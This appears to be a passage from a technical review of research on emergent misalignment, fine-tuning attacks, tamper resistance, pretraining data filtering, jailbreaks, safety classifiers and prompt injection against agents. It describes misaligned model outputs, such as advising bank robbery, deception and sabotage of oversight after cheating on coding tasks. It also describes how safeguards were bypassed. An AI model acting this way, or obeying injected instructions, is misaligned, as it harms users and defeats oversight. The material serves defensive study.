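Fine-tuning can also change behaviour other than refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples from the *Sleeper Agents* data, in which coding requests are answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This effect, in which training on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour across many others, is called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the effect disappeared when the requests presented the same code as educational, so the insecure code alone cannot explain it.

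OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong datasets made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to notice.

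Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues infer that the pretrained model already contained something like a malicious character that training could easily strengthen. But when they trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, which is closer to what might happen by accident, they saw more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

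They used a sparse autoencoder to look for this character in the activations. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the altered models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention-head locations were the same in every misaligned model it studied. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used activations recorded before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards.

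These results support the persona explanation but do not rule out others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two alternatives, the intent implied by the training data and properties of the training process, and notes that researchers have not tested the explanations against each other in a common setting. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that work on internal features depends on subjective definitions. It asks instead whether the base model already treats the narrow task and the later questions as similar, which would make the spread of misalignment between them less surprising.

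The effect is also much less universal than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code and compared the two versions' alignment scores. Positive numbers mean the insecure version scored worse, and an asterisk marks a difference that chance could explain.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
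| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34* | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99* | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34* | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | −1.46 to 0.33 | −0.48 to 0.35 |

Only the first two models showed a consistent effect. Both are very large, which is some reason for concern about the leading models, though a 120-billion-parameter model showed no effect.

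Fine-tuning on harmless data can produce similar rates of misalignment. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent replies were misaligned after fine-tuning on odd aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after fine-tuning on a taste for toilet humour, compared with 4.0% for insecure code in another study. Because the figures come from different studies, they can't show that the causes are the same, but they weaken the claim that a few percent of bad replies must come from malicious training data. The measurement is also unstable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the rate for identical replies changed substantially with the judge or the threshold.

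It is also unclear how easily a developer can reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery that depended largely on the length of the replies in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three mitigations reduced misalignment, but contextual triggers could still elicit some of it. A good score after a short repair may therefore mean only that the tests no longer bring out the behaviour.

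### Safeguards in fine-tuning services

A provider that keeps the weights can screen a customer's data, control the training, and test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 100 plainly harmful training examples. The tools flagged between 17% and 27% of the answers, while GPT-4, with the usage policy in its prompt, flagged all 100. Screening can therefore catch explicit harm that those tools missed, but it requires the provider to inspect data that may be confidential.

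Screening cannot catch all harmful training data, because data can make a model less safe without containing anything forbidden. Alpaca and a set of subtly wrong answers about car maintenance are both examples. A provider can also mix its own safety examples into every customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 refusals to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. Adding 1,000 refusals did no better, and the rate before fine-tuning was 5.5%. The constrained training objective from 2024 seems more promising for a fine-tuning service, since the provider controls the training.

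Testing after fine-tuning should include questions unrelated to the customer's data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as appearing in a small share of replies but across many topics, which makes it much easier to find than a backdoor. If 4% of replies are misaligned, a sample of 74 independent replies has a 95% chance of including at least one misaligned reply. The provider should also run the same questions on the original model, or it may blame fine-tuning for a fault that was already there. It can also examine activations, where the persona feature sometimes indicated misalignment before sampled replies did. None of these tests rules out a planted backdoor.

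Limiting which models customers can fine-tune reduces the possible harm if other measures fail. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the largest frontier model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service in mid-2026 was the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. A provider can also restrict who may fine-tune, filter the fine-tuned model's replies, or withdraw the model. Li and colleagues found that defences built for one phase of fine-tuning seldom stop attacks from another, so a provider has good reason to combine all these measures.

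### Tamper resistance in open-weight models

Someone who downloads the weights can skip all of those safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the developer cannot restrict access to a public file or filter its use on other people's computers. Any protection has to be in the weights before release. Tamper resistance is a model's ability to keep its safeguards when someone alters its weights or activations.

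One approach extends adversarial training from inputs to parameters. In simplified form, the developer looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\;\text{harm}\big(A(\theta)\big)$$

while preserving the model's ordinary abilities. Here *A* is a fine-tuning attack from a set 𝒜, and *A*(θ) is the model it produces. The training program simulates attacks and adjusts the starting weights so that they fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced a method of this kind called TAR, claimed that it was the first to withstand a rigorous set of attacks.

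The claim did not hold up well in later tests by other groups, which found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent. TAR may have struggled because the simulated attacks covered too little of what a real attacker can do. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), researchers often report that their defences survive thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best survive only several hundred when outsiders test them.

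In *TamperBench*, the broadest recent test, Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and method, they tried 40 settings and selected the most harmful result that reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the results can mislead. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, so its willingness to answer was probably of little use.

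A grader scored replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model reached at least 0.74 in the worst case. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had already reduced the knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before tampering. Smaller trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so larger models weren't more resistant to tampering.

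Some defences worked against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful, and tuned the defences for that case. One defence, Booster, then reduced the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither of the two tuned defences brought any model's score below 0.82. Such methods might therefore be useful against accidental damage, or in a fine-tuning service where screening removes most harmful data, but they offer little against someone who controls the whole process. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, add that developers have tested these defences against too narrow a range of attacks.

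### Leaving out hazardous knowledge

Those defences all try to stop a model from using something it has learned, whereas O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from learning dangerous biology. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version of the pipeline a small classifier then decided which of these to remove. The strongest filter used only keywords and removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

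The tests used public biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this four-choice test, so questions that other models could answer from the choices alone were removed. Filtered models performed no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately, and they showed no apparent loss on unrelated subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after pretraining could resist. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid the protection in those other models but did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered ones.

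In absolute terms, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is a modest barrier. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used 305 million tokens, equal to less than 0.06% of the models' earlier training data. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data would be harder to obtain than computing time. The harmless stand-in dataset and its test cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much the need for such data would slow a capable group.

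Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood every combined attack. A closed service could make use of this ability by giving only trusted scientists access to a database of the missing knowledge.

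Filtering seems much less useful against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic text, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A filter can remove the relatively few documents that contain facts about a specialised technique, but a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from almost any text.

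Estimates of how much filtering helps vary. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), restoring knowledge to models of 1.8 billion parameters took only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after a leading unlearning method. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents raised this to 13 times. Larger models needed less data to recover the knowledge, relative to the computation spent on pretraining, but filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. *Deep Ignorance* tested different knowledge and used different attacks and measures of recovery, so the tenfold advantage it found may not be typical.

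The strongest recent result comes from combining filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and interrupted pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many medical tokens as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by adding false biology documents late in training, but found no clear benefit. Suppression during pretraining looks promising, but it still needs to be tested on large models and hazardous subjects, against attackers who know how it works.

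### The case for and against release

Open weights let outsiders study a model in ways that a query service doesn't allow. The trigger scanner and many of the activation probes discussed earlier need them, and so did most of the replications that corrected early claims about emergent misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues also list transparency and less concentrated power as benefits. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and a researcher can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. These benefits are substantial for defenders, particularly those outside large developers.

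A developer cannot take back open weights after releasing them. Any attack discovered later will also work on the copies already downloaded, so even an accurate test of tamper resistance covers only the attacks known at the time. A developer who waits can still release the model next year.

The balance between the benefits and risks of releasing a model's weights depends on what the release adds to the models already available. O'Brien and colleagues published their models partly because these were weaker than existing open ones, but withheld the text they had filtered out of the training data. Releasing a model near the frontier carries more risk. Open models trail closed ones by several months to a year, so defenders have some time to see what a given level of ability makes possible before anyone can download a model that has it.

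Given the results of *TamperBench*, developers should assume that somebody will remove a model's refusals soon after release. Before releasing the weights, they should therefore test what the model can do without refusals and base the decision on that. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were testing this thoroughly in 2025, though such a test is cheap compared with training the model.

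## Hostile prompts and safety classifiers

If the insurer's payment program, like any ordinary software, contains a line that blocks transfers above £10,000, it blocks every one of them, however the request is worded. A model's refusal is a learned tendency instead of a fixed rule. Post-training makes a refusal more probable when a request resembles the harmful requests in the training data. For an unfamiliar request, the probability depends on how the model generalises, and nobody can tell from the parameters whether it will be high enough. The model may also refuse a request once and answer it the next time, because it usually picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns.

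Developers therefore add safety classifiers. These are also learned systems and make mistakes, but each has one narrow task, and developers can retrain it without changing the main model. A classifier that checks the model's output can also catch harmful text regardless of the prompt that produced it. The attacker then needs an input that both gets the model to comply and evades the classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested these layers on a sample of hostile prompts. A version of Anthropic's Claude without refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding a classifier on the input lowered it to 2%, and classifiers on both input and output lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is probably low because the prompt writers had often changed the question so much that an honest answer was no longer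 harmful.

### From written rules to classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject. A non-expert trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an occasional success would be of little use. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This somewhat overstates the protection, since a real attacker could try again or look up a missing step elsewhere.

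The developer first writes a constitution, which lists in plain English what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. The blocked subjects include acquiring restricted chemicals, for example, and the allowed subjects include high-school chemistry. The constitution must list allowed subjects because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples may learn to block chemistry in general.

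A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. To make the examples more varied, the developer uses programs to translate and paraphrase them, and a model to write simulated attacks. The developer also adds ordinary harmless conversations. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new training data, which is much quicker than asking people to write thousands of examples.

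The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier checks the reply while the main model is still writing it, because users expect to see it as it is written. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Because the system cannot undo a stop, the later part of training uses the classifier's highest estimate so far as its prediction at each token. An early false alarm in a harmless reply is therefore penalized at every later token too.

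### What the first tests measured

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. No report contained more than five fully detailed answers, though the best tester got six by combining several reports.

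That is strong resistance, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for any company to sell it. Refusing more requests makes a classifier more robust, and one that blocked everything would be the most robust of all. The most successful reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, so their scores probably overstate how much useful information the testers obtained. But testers were paid once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to develop an attack further.

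One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software bug. The output classifier correctly flagged the response, but the system still sent users up to 128 more tokens. Tests therefore need to cover the whole system that people will use.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons alone that was cheaper to run, with smaller classifiers, more permitted categories and new thresholds. It blocked 95% of a held-out set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model's own refusals. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in their sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

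The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore done on one system, and the low refusal rate was measured on another, which nobody in the study tried to defeat by hand. How often users are wrongly refused also depends on how much a constitution covers. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the resulting system wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

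### Why screening happens in stages

When harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a very small error rate can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If these then go to a second, more careful classifier that clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones, about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones will remain flagged.

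| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| Alarms from the first classifier | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Alarms that the second classifier confirms | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

With one stage, more than 99% of the people the system blocked would have done nothing wrong. A second stage cuts the number of harmless requests blocked from 10,000 to 100, and the system misses only about five more harmful ones. The second classifier runs on about one request in a thousand, so even if it costs 100 times as much per request as the first, it adds only about 10% to the total cost. A false alarm at the first stage uses computing time but does not annoy a user, so the developer can also set that stage to flag more requests and catch some of the harmful ones it would otherwise miss.

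The example assumes that the two classifiers make independent mistakes, which is less likely if both learned from the same data.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next generation of classifiers, which run in stages. The team first built an "exchange classifier" that judges each reply together with the user's question, since a reply can look harmless on its own. It was more robust than the earlier pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute. The team then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on about 10% of traffic. The smaller classifier used roughly a third as much compute per request, but because it ran on all traffic, it accounted for 77% of the total compute.

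The final version replaces that first classifier with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's activations. Anthropic used the same kind of probe to detect sleeper agents. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

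Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin with exactly the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's raw score *z* over the last *M* = 16 tokens and gave each position in the conversation a weight:

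$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k},\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

A high score means that the probe rates the text as harmful, and τ, which is set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If the average score is −4 in the innocent opening and 3 where the harm appears, a position in the harmful part has e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight of one in the opening. The probe can then score the opening as innocent with almost no penalty. The averaging also keeps one odd token from stopping a whole reply.

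In the finished system, the probe monitors every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. Combining them helps because they disagree more often than two separate classifiers did, although Anthropic trained all of them on similar data. During a month of background testing on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

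| System | Computing cost, earlier generation = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here means an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one such attack, but it did not get answers to all eight questions.

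The new system clearly uses less compute, but its other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which came from a different system with a different constitution. They measured the earlier generation's rate at 0.073%, so refusals fell by about a third, rather than the sevenfold drop that the older figure suggests. At the earlier generation's vulnerability rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The systems also protected different models, and the questions changed between rounds.

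A bounty programme can also miss what better-equipped attackers find. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the version that uses two classifiers in stages, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version may be stronger, but one group's failure to find a universal jailbreak cannot establish that.

### What independent testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks AI safeguards in cooperation with the companies that build them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had examined. But for two leading models released six months apart, the expert time needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The testers used a publicly known weakness against the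 first model but needed a new attack for the second. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

Other subjects had much weaker protection. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that breaking one model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Developers had put most of their effort into biology. AISI adds that subjects with fewer legitimate uses are easier to defend without obstructing ordinary users. Cybersecurity is hard to defend because someone repairing a flaw and someone exploiting it may ask the same question.

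By 2026, at least one company's cyber safeguards took about as long to defeat as the stronger biological ones had. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI experts testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. This took about six hours, according to the news site Digital Today. That is close to the earlier seven hours, but the similarity is only suggestive because the tests used different models, questions and success criteria.

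AISI found little sign that more capable models are harder to break. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. This fits the mixed results that Howe and colleagues got when they tested larger models. AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing defences. For a customer comparing the robustness of two models, the developers' safeguard tests are therefore better evidence than the models' capability scores.

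Expert hours may become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, the difficulty of an attack depends on computing time and on how many queries the developer allows before suspending an account. Delaying one expert by a few hours also gives little protection if someone can then publish the attack. Delay still helps somewhat if the developer uses the time to detect the attempts. AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the leading models give society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

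### Training the model against attacks

Developers can also make the refusals themselves harder to break, using a version of the robust training formula described earlier. An attacker model writes hostile prompts, a judge picks out those that drew harmful replies, and the developer trains the main model to refuse them. The developer then runs the attacker again on the improved model. The training must also include harmless requests on similar subjects, or the model will learn to refuse too much. The method is limited by how well the attacker model searches for hostile text.

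Latent adversarial training partly avoids this problem. The training program leaves the prompt *x* alone and alters the model's activations *h*(*x*):

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(\theta,\,h_\theta(x)+\delta,\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *y* is the desired reply, such as a refusal. Activations are continuous numbers, so a program can calculate which small change δ does the most damage, as it can with the pixels of an image. A model that still refuses after such a change may resist prompts that no attacker has thought of. But there may be no prompt that produces the altered activations, in which case the model is trained against an attack that cannot happen. A real prompt may also move the activations further than ε allows. For these reasons, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and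 colleagues, 2025) treats attacks on activations mostly as a development tool.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model since September 2026, refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's test set, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it credits new robustness training for much of the improvement. Refusals alone are not enough when 8.5% of the jailbreaks get through, so OpenAI also runs classifiers on Astra's traffic, looks for misuse afterwards, and refuses more from accounts it considers risky.

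OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two further kinds of test, and Astra did better than its predecessors in both. The first used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so the comparison with those models favours Astra. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, which at least checks that Astra had not merely learned one attacker's habits. In the second, attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. This result is more convincing because the attackers were new to Astra and could adapt.

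### How to test a defence

An attacker sees the defence before choosing an attack, so a fair test lets the tester do the same. Schwinn and colleagues (2025) counted more than 50 published defences against adversarial examples that later researchers broke with adaptive attacks. They doubted that outsiders would do this for language models, because the work takes far more resources. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

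The tester also has to fix the goal in advance. Sharma and colleagues did this with ten questions and a scoring guide for each, but still found testers gaming the guide. Somebody has to choose the questions, too. AISI's continuing tests of biological safeguards at OpenAI use the company's own definition of misuse. That is a reasonable way to check whether the safeguards do what OpenAI intends, but it cannot show whether the definition leaves something out.

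A defence's test result means little without knowing how many queries, how much time and how much computing power the attacker had. OpenAI reports its adaptive tests by number of attempts and counts a defence as successful only if it holds every time, because even a small failure rate adds up over many attempts.

Finally, the tester should run the same system, with the same thresholds, on ordinary traffic to check for excessive refusals, like those of the prototype that refused 44% of conversations. An average over all users can hide frequent refusals for a few groups, such as chemistry teachers or people who repair software, so the test should report those groups separately. OpenAI has said it expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate security work more than it would like.

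Schwinn and colleagues argue that most current tests are too complicated to show progress. A typical test combines a varied set of harmful requests, an attack and a language model as judge, and changing any of these can change the result. Some tests include requests for copyrighted text, so a model whose developer never tried to stop it from reproducing such text looks less robust even though no attack has changed its behaviour. Automated attacks are also so weak that a defence may withstand them only because the search was poor. In image research, by contrast, an attacker without limits could always succeed by replacing the whole picture, so if a defence withstood even that attacker, the test had to be faulty.

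They propose smaller problems with definite answers. One is to train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular input. The tester knows that a successful attack exists and can check for the key with an ordinary program, so if no attack is found, the search method must be at fault. Another is to test only whether a model can be made to use slurs, which a program can detect without judging harm. They also want researchers to prefer open models, whose behaviour doesn't change between experiments.

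Schwinn and colleagues themselves discuss at length the objection that a defence can do well on such a problem and still fail in the world. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when the colours or the weather changed. People have also found weaknesses in leading chat models that automated attacks missed. And a real attacker faces a whole system, with filters and account monitoring, while a secret-key test covers only the model.

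Like Rando and colleagues, Schwinn and colleagues intend the small problems to supplement realistic tests, which answers much of this. A secret key is a good way to compare attack algorithms but a poor basis for releasing a product. The gap between 5 hours and 10 minutes on the same model supports both sides. A single score for all kinds of harm would have hidden the gap, which is a reason to test each kind separately. But a careful test of biology alone would have missed the weakness everywhere else.

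## Agents that read untrusted material

A jailbreak comes from the person using the model, so a refusal is an acceptable outcome. With prompt injection, the user is innocent and the attacker is whoever wrote the e-mail, web page or document that the agent reads. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the document. The harm depends on what the agent can do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless to an isolated chatbot and dangerous to an agent that can change a database.

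### One stream of tokens

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose a program takes a customer's name from a web form and pastes it into a command in SQL, the language of most databases. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with an empty slot and the name separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the slot, so nothing in the slot can become a command.

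A language model has no such slot. At step *t*, an agent chooses its next action from a probability distribution:

$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid s,\,u,\,a_1,o_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},o_{t-1})$$

Here *s* is the developer's standing instructions, *u* is the user's request, and each *o* is the result of an earlier action *a*, such as the text of an e-mail. Developers put markers between these parts, and post-training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are tokens too, and everything to the right of the bar goes into the same calculation. The model will usually treat the e-mail as information rather than as instructions, but this isn't guaranteed.

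In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares a language model to a confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

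### What an attacker needs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The assistant needs tools to read and send e-mail. Now suppose the e-mail's sender has added an instruction to forward the user's other messages to an outside address. If the assistant follows it, it uses the same tools to steal those messages.

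This theft is possible only if the assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Simon Willison, a programmer who helped popularise the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant with no access to the user's other messages has nothing for an attacker to steal, and one that reads only what its user wrote gives the attacker no way in. An assistant that can draft a reminder but not send it may still be deceived, but it can't pass the messages to the attacker.

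An agent's means of sending data out is easy to overlook, because even an assistant that can only open web pages can leak data in the addresses it requests. Other kinds of damage require fewer conditions. An insurer's agent that reads untrusted content and can pay claims could lose the company money without revealing anything private.

### Teaching the model whom to obey

Training-based defences try to make the model itself ignore planted instructions. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy trains a model to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, and both over anything in a document. Meta-SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that serve the user over answers that follow the planted text. In SecOPD, the model learns from a teacher model given the same material without the injection.

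Researchers often test agents against these attacks with AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates office work, a Slack workspace, travel booking and banking. Each test combines an ordinary user task with an attacker's task, and software checks which the agent completed. Its attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent completes the attacker's task. An agent could score 0% by stopping work whenever it read something suspicious, so researchers also count how many user tasks it completes, with and without an attack.

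Developers often harden agents the way they harden refusals, by retraining on attacks that worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks gives a safer agent. It used two programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that use reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

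He and colleagues retrained the model on each collection and tested it on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks it had not seen. One attack used prewritten text, and the other two revised their text over up to about 250 attempts per task. The worst of the three attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other model in 11. They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and also tried a collection from their own program, PIPETTE.

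| Hijacked tasks out of 40, worst of three attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's | Trained on PIPETTE's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct actions | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of correct actions | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The larger collection did worse in three of four comparisons, but two of those gaps are only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 19 and 11 would occur by chance about one time in ten. The two Llama collections were nearly the same size, so we can learn little from them about the effect of size. The results show that training on two thirds more attacks brought no clear benefit, which is reason enough to distrust a vendor who advertises only how many attacks its agent trained on.

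He and colleagues think the missing ingredient was variety. Once an attack program finds one way to override the user's request, it can collect rewards by rewording it for task after task. To measure this, they had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, turned the descriptions into lists of numbers, and looked for a small set of recurring strategies:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1}$$

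Each column of *X* represents one description, each column of *D* is a strategy, and Γ records which strategies each attack combines. The first term penalises a poor match, and the second penalises explaining an attack with many strategies. A grader then scores how well the known strategies explain a new attack, from 0 to 1. On this measure, the two older programs stopped producing new kinds of attack early in their training.

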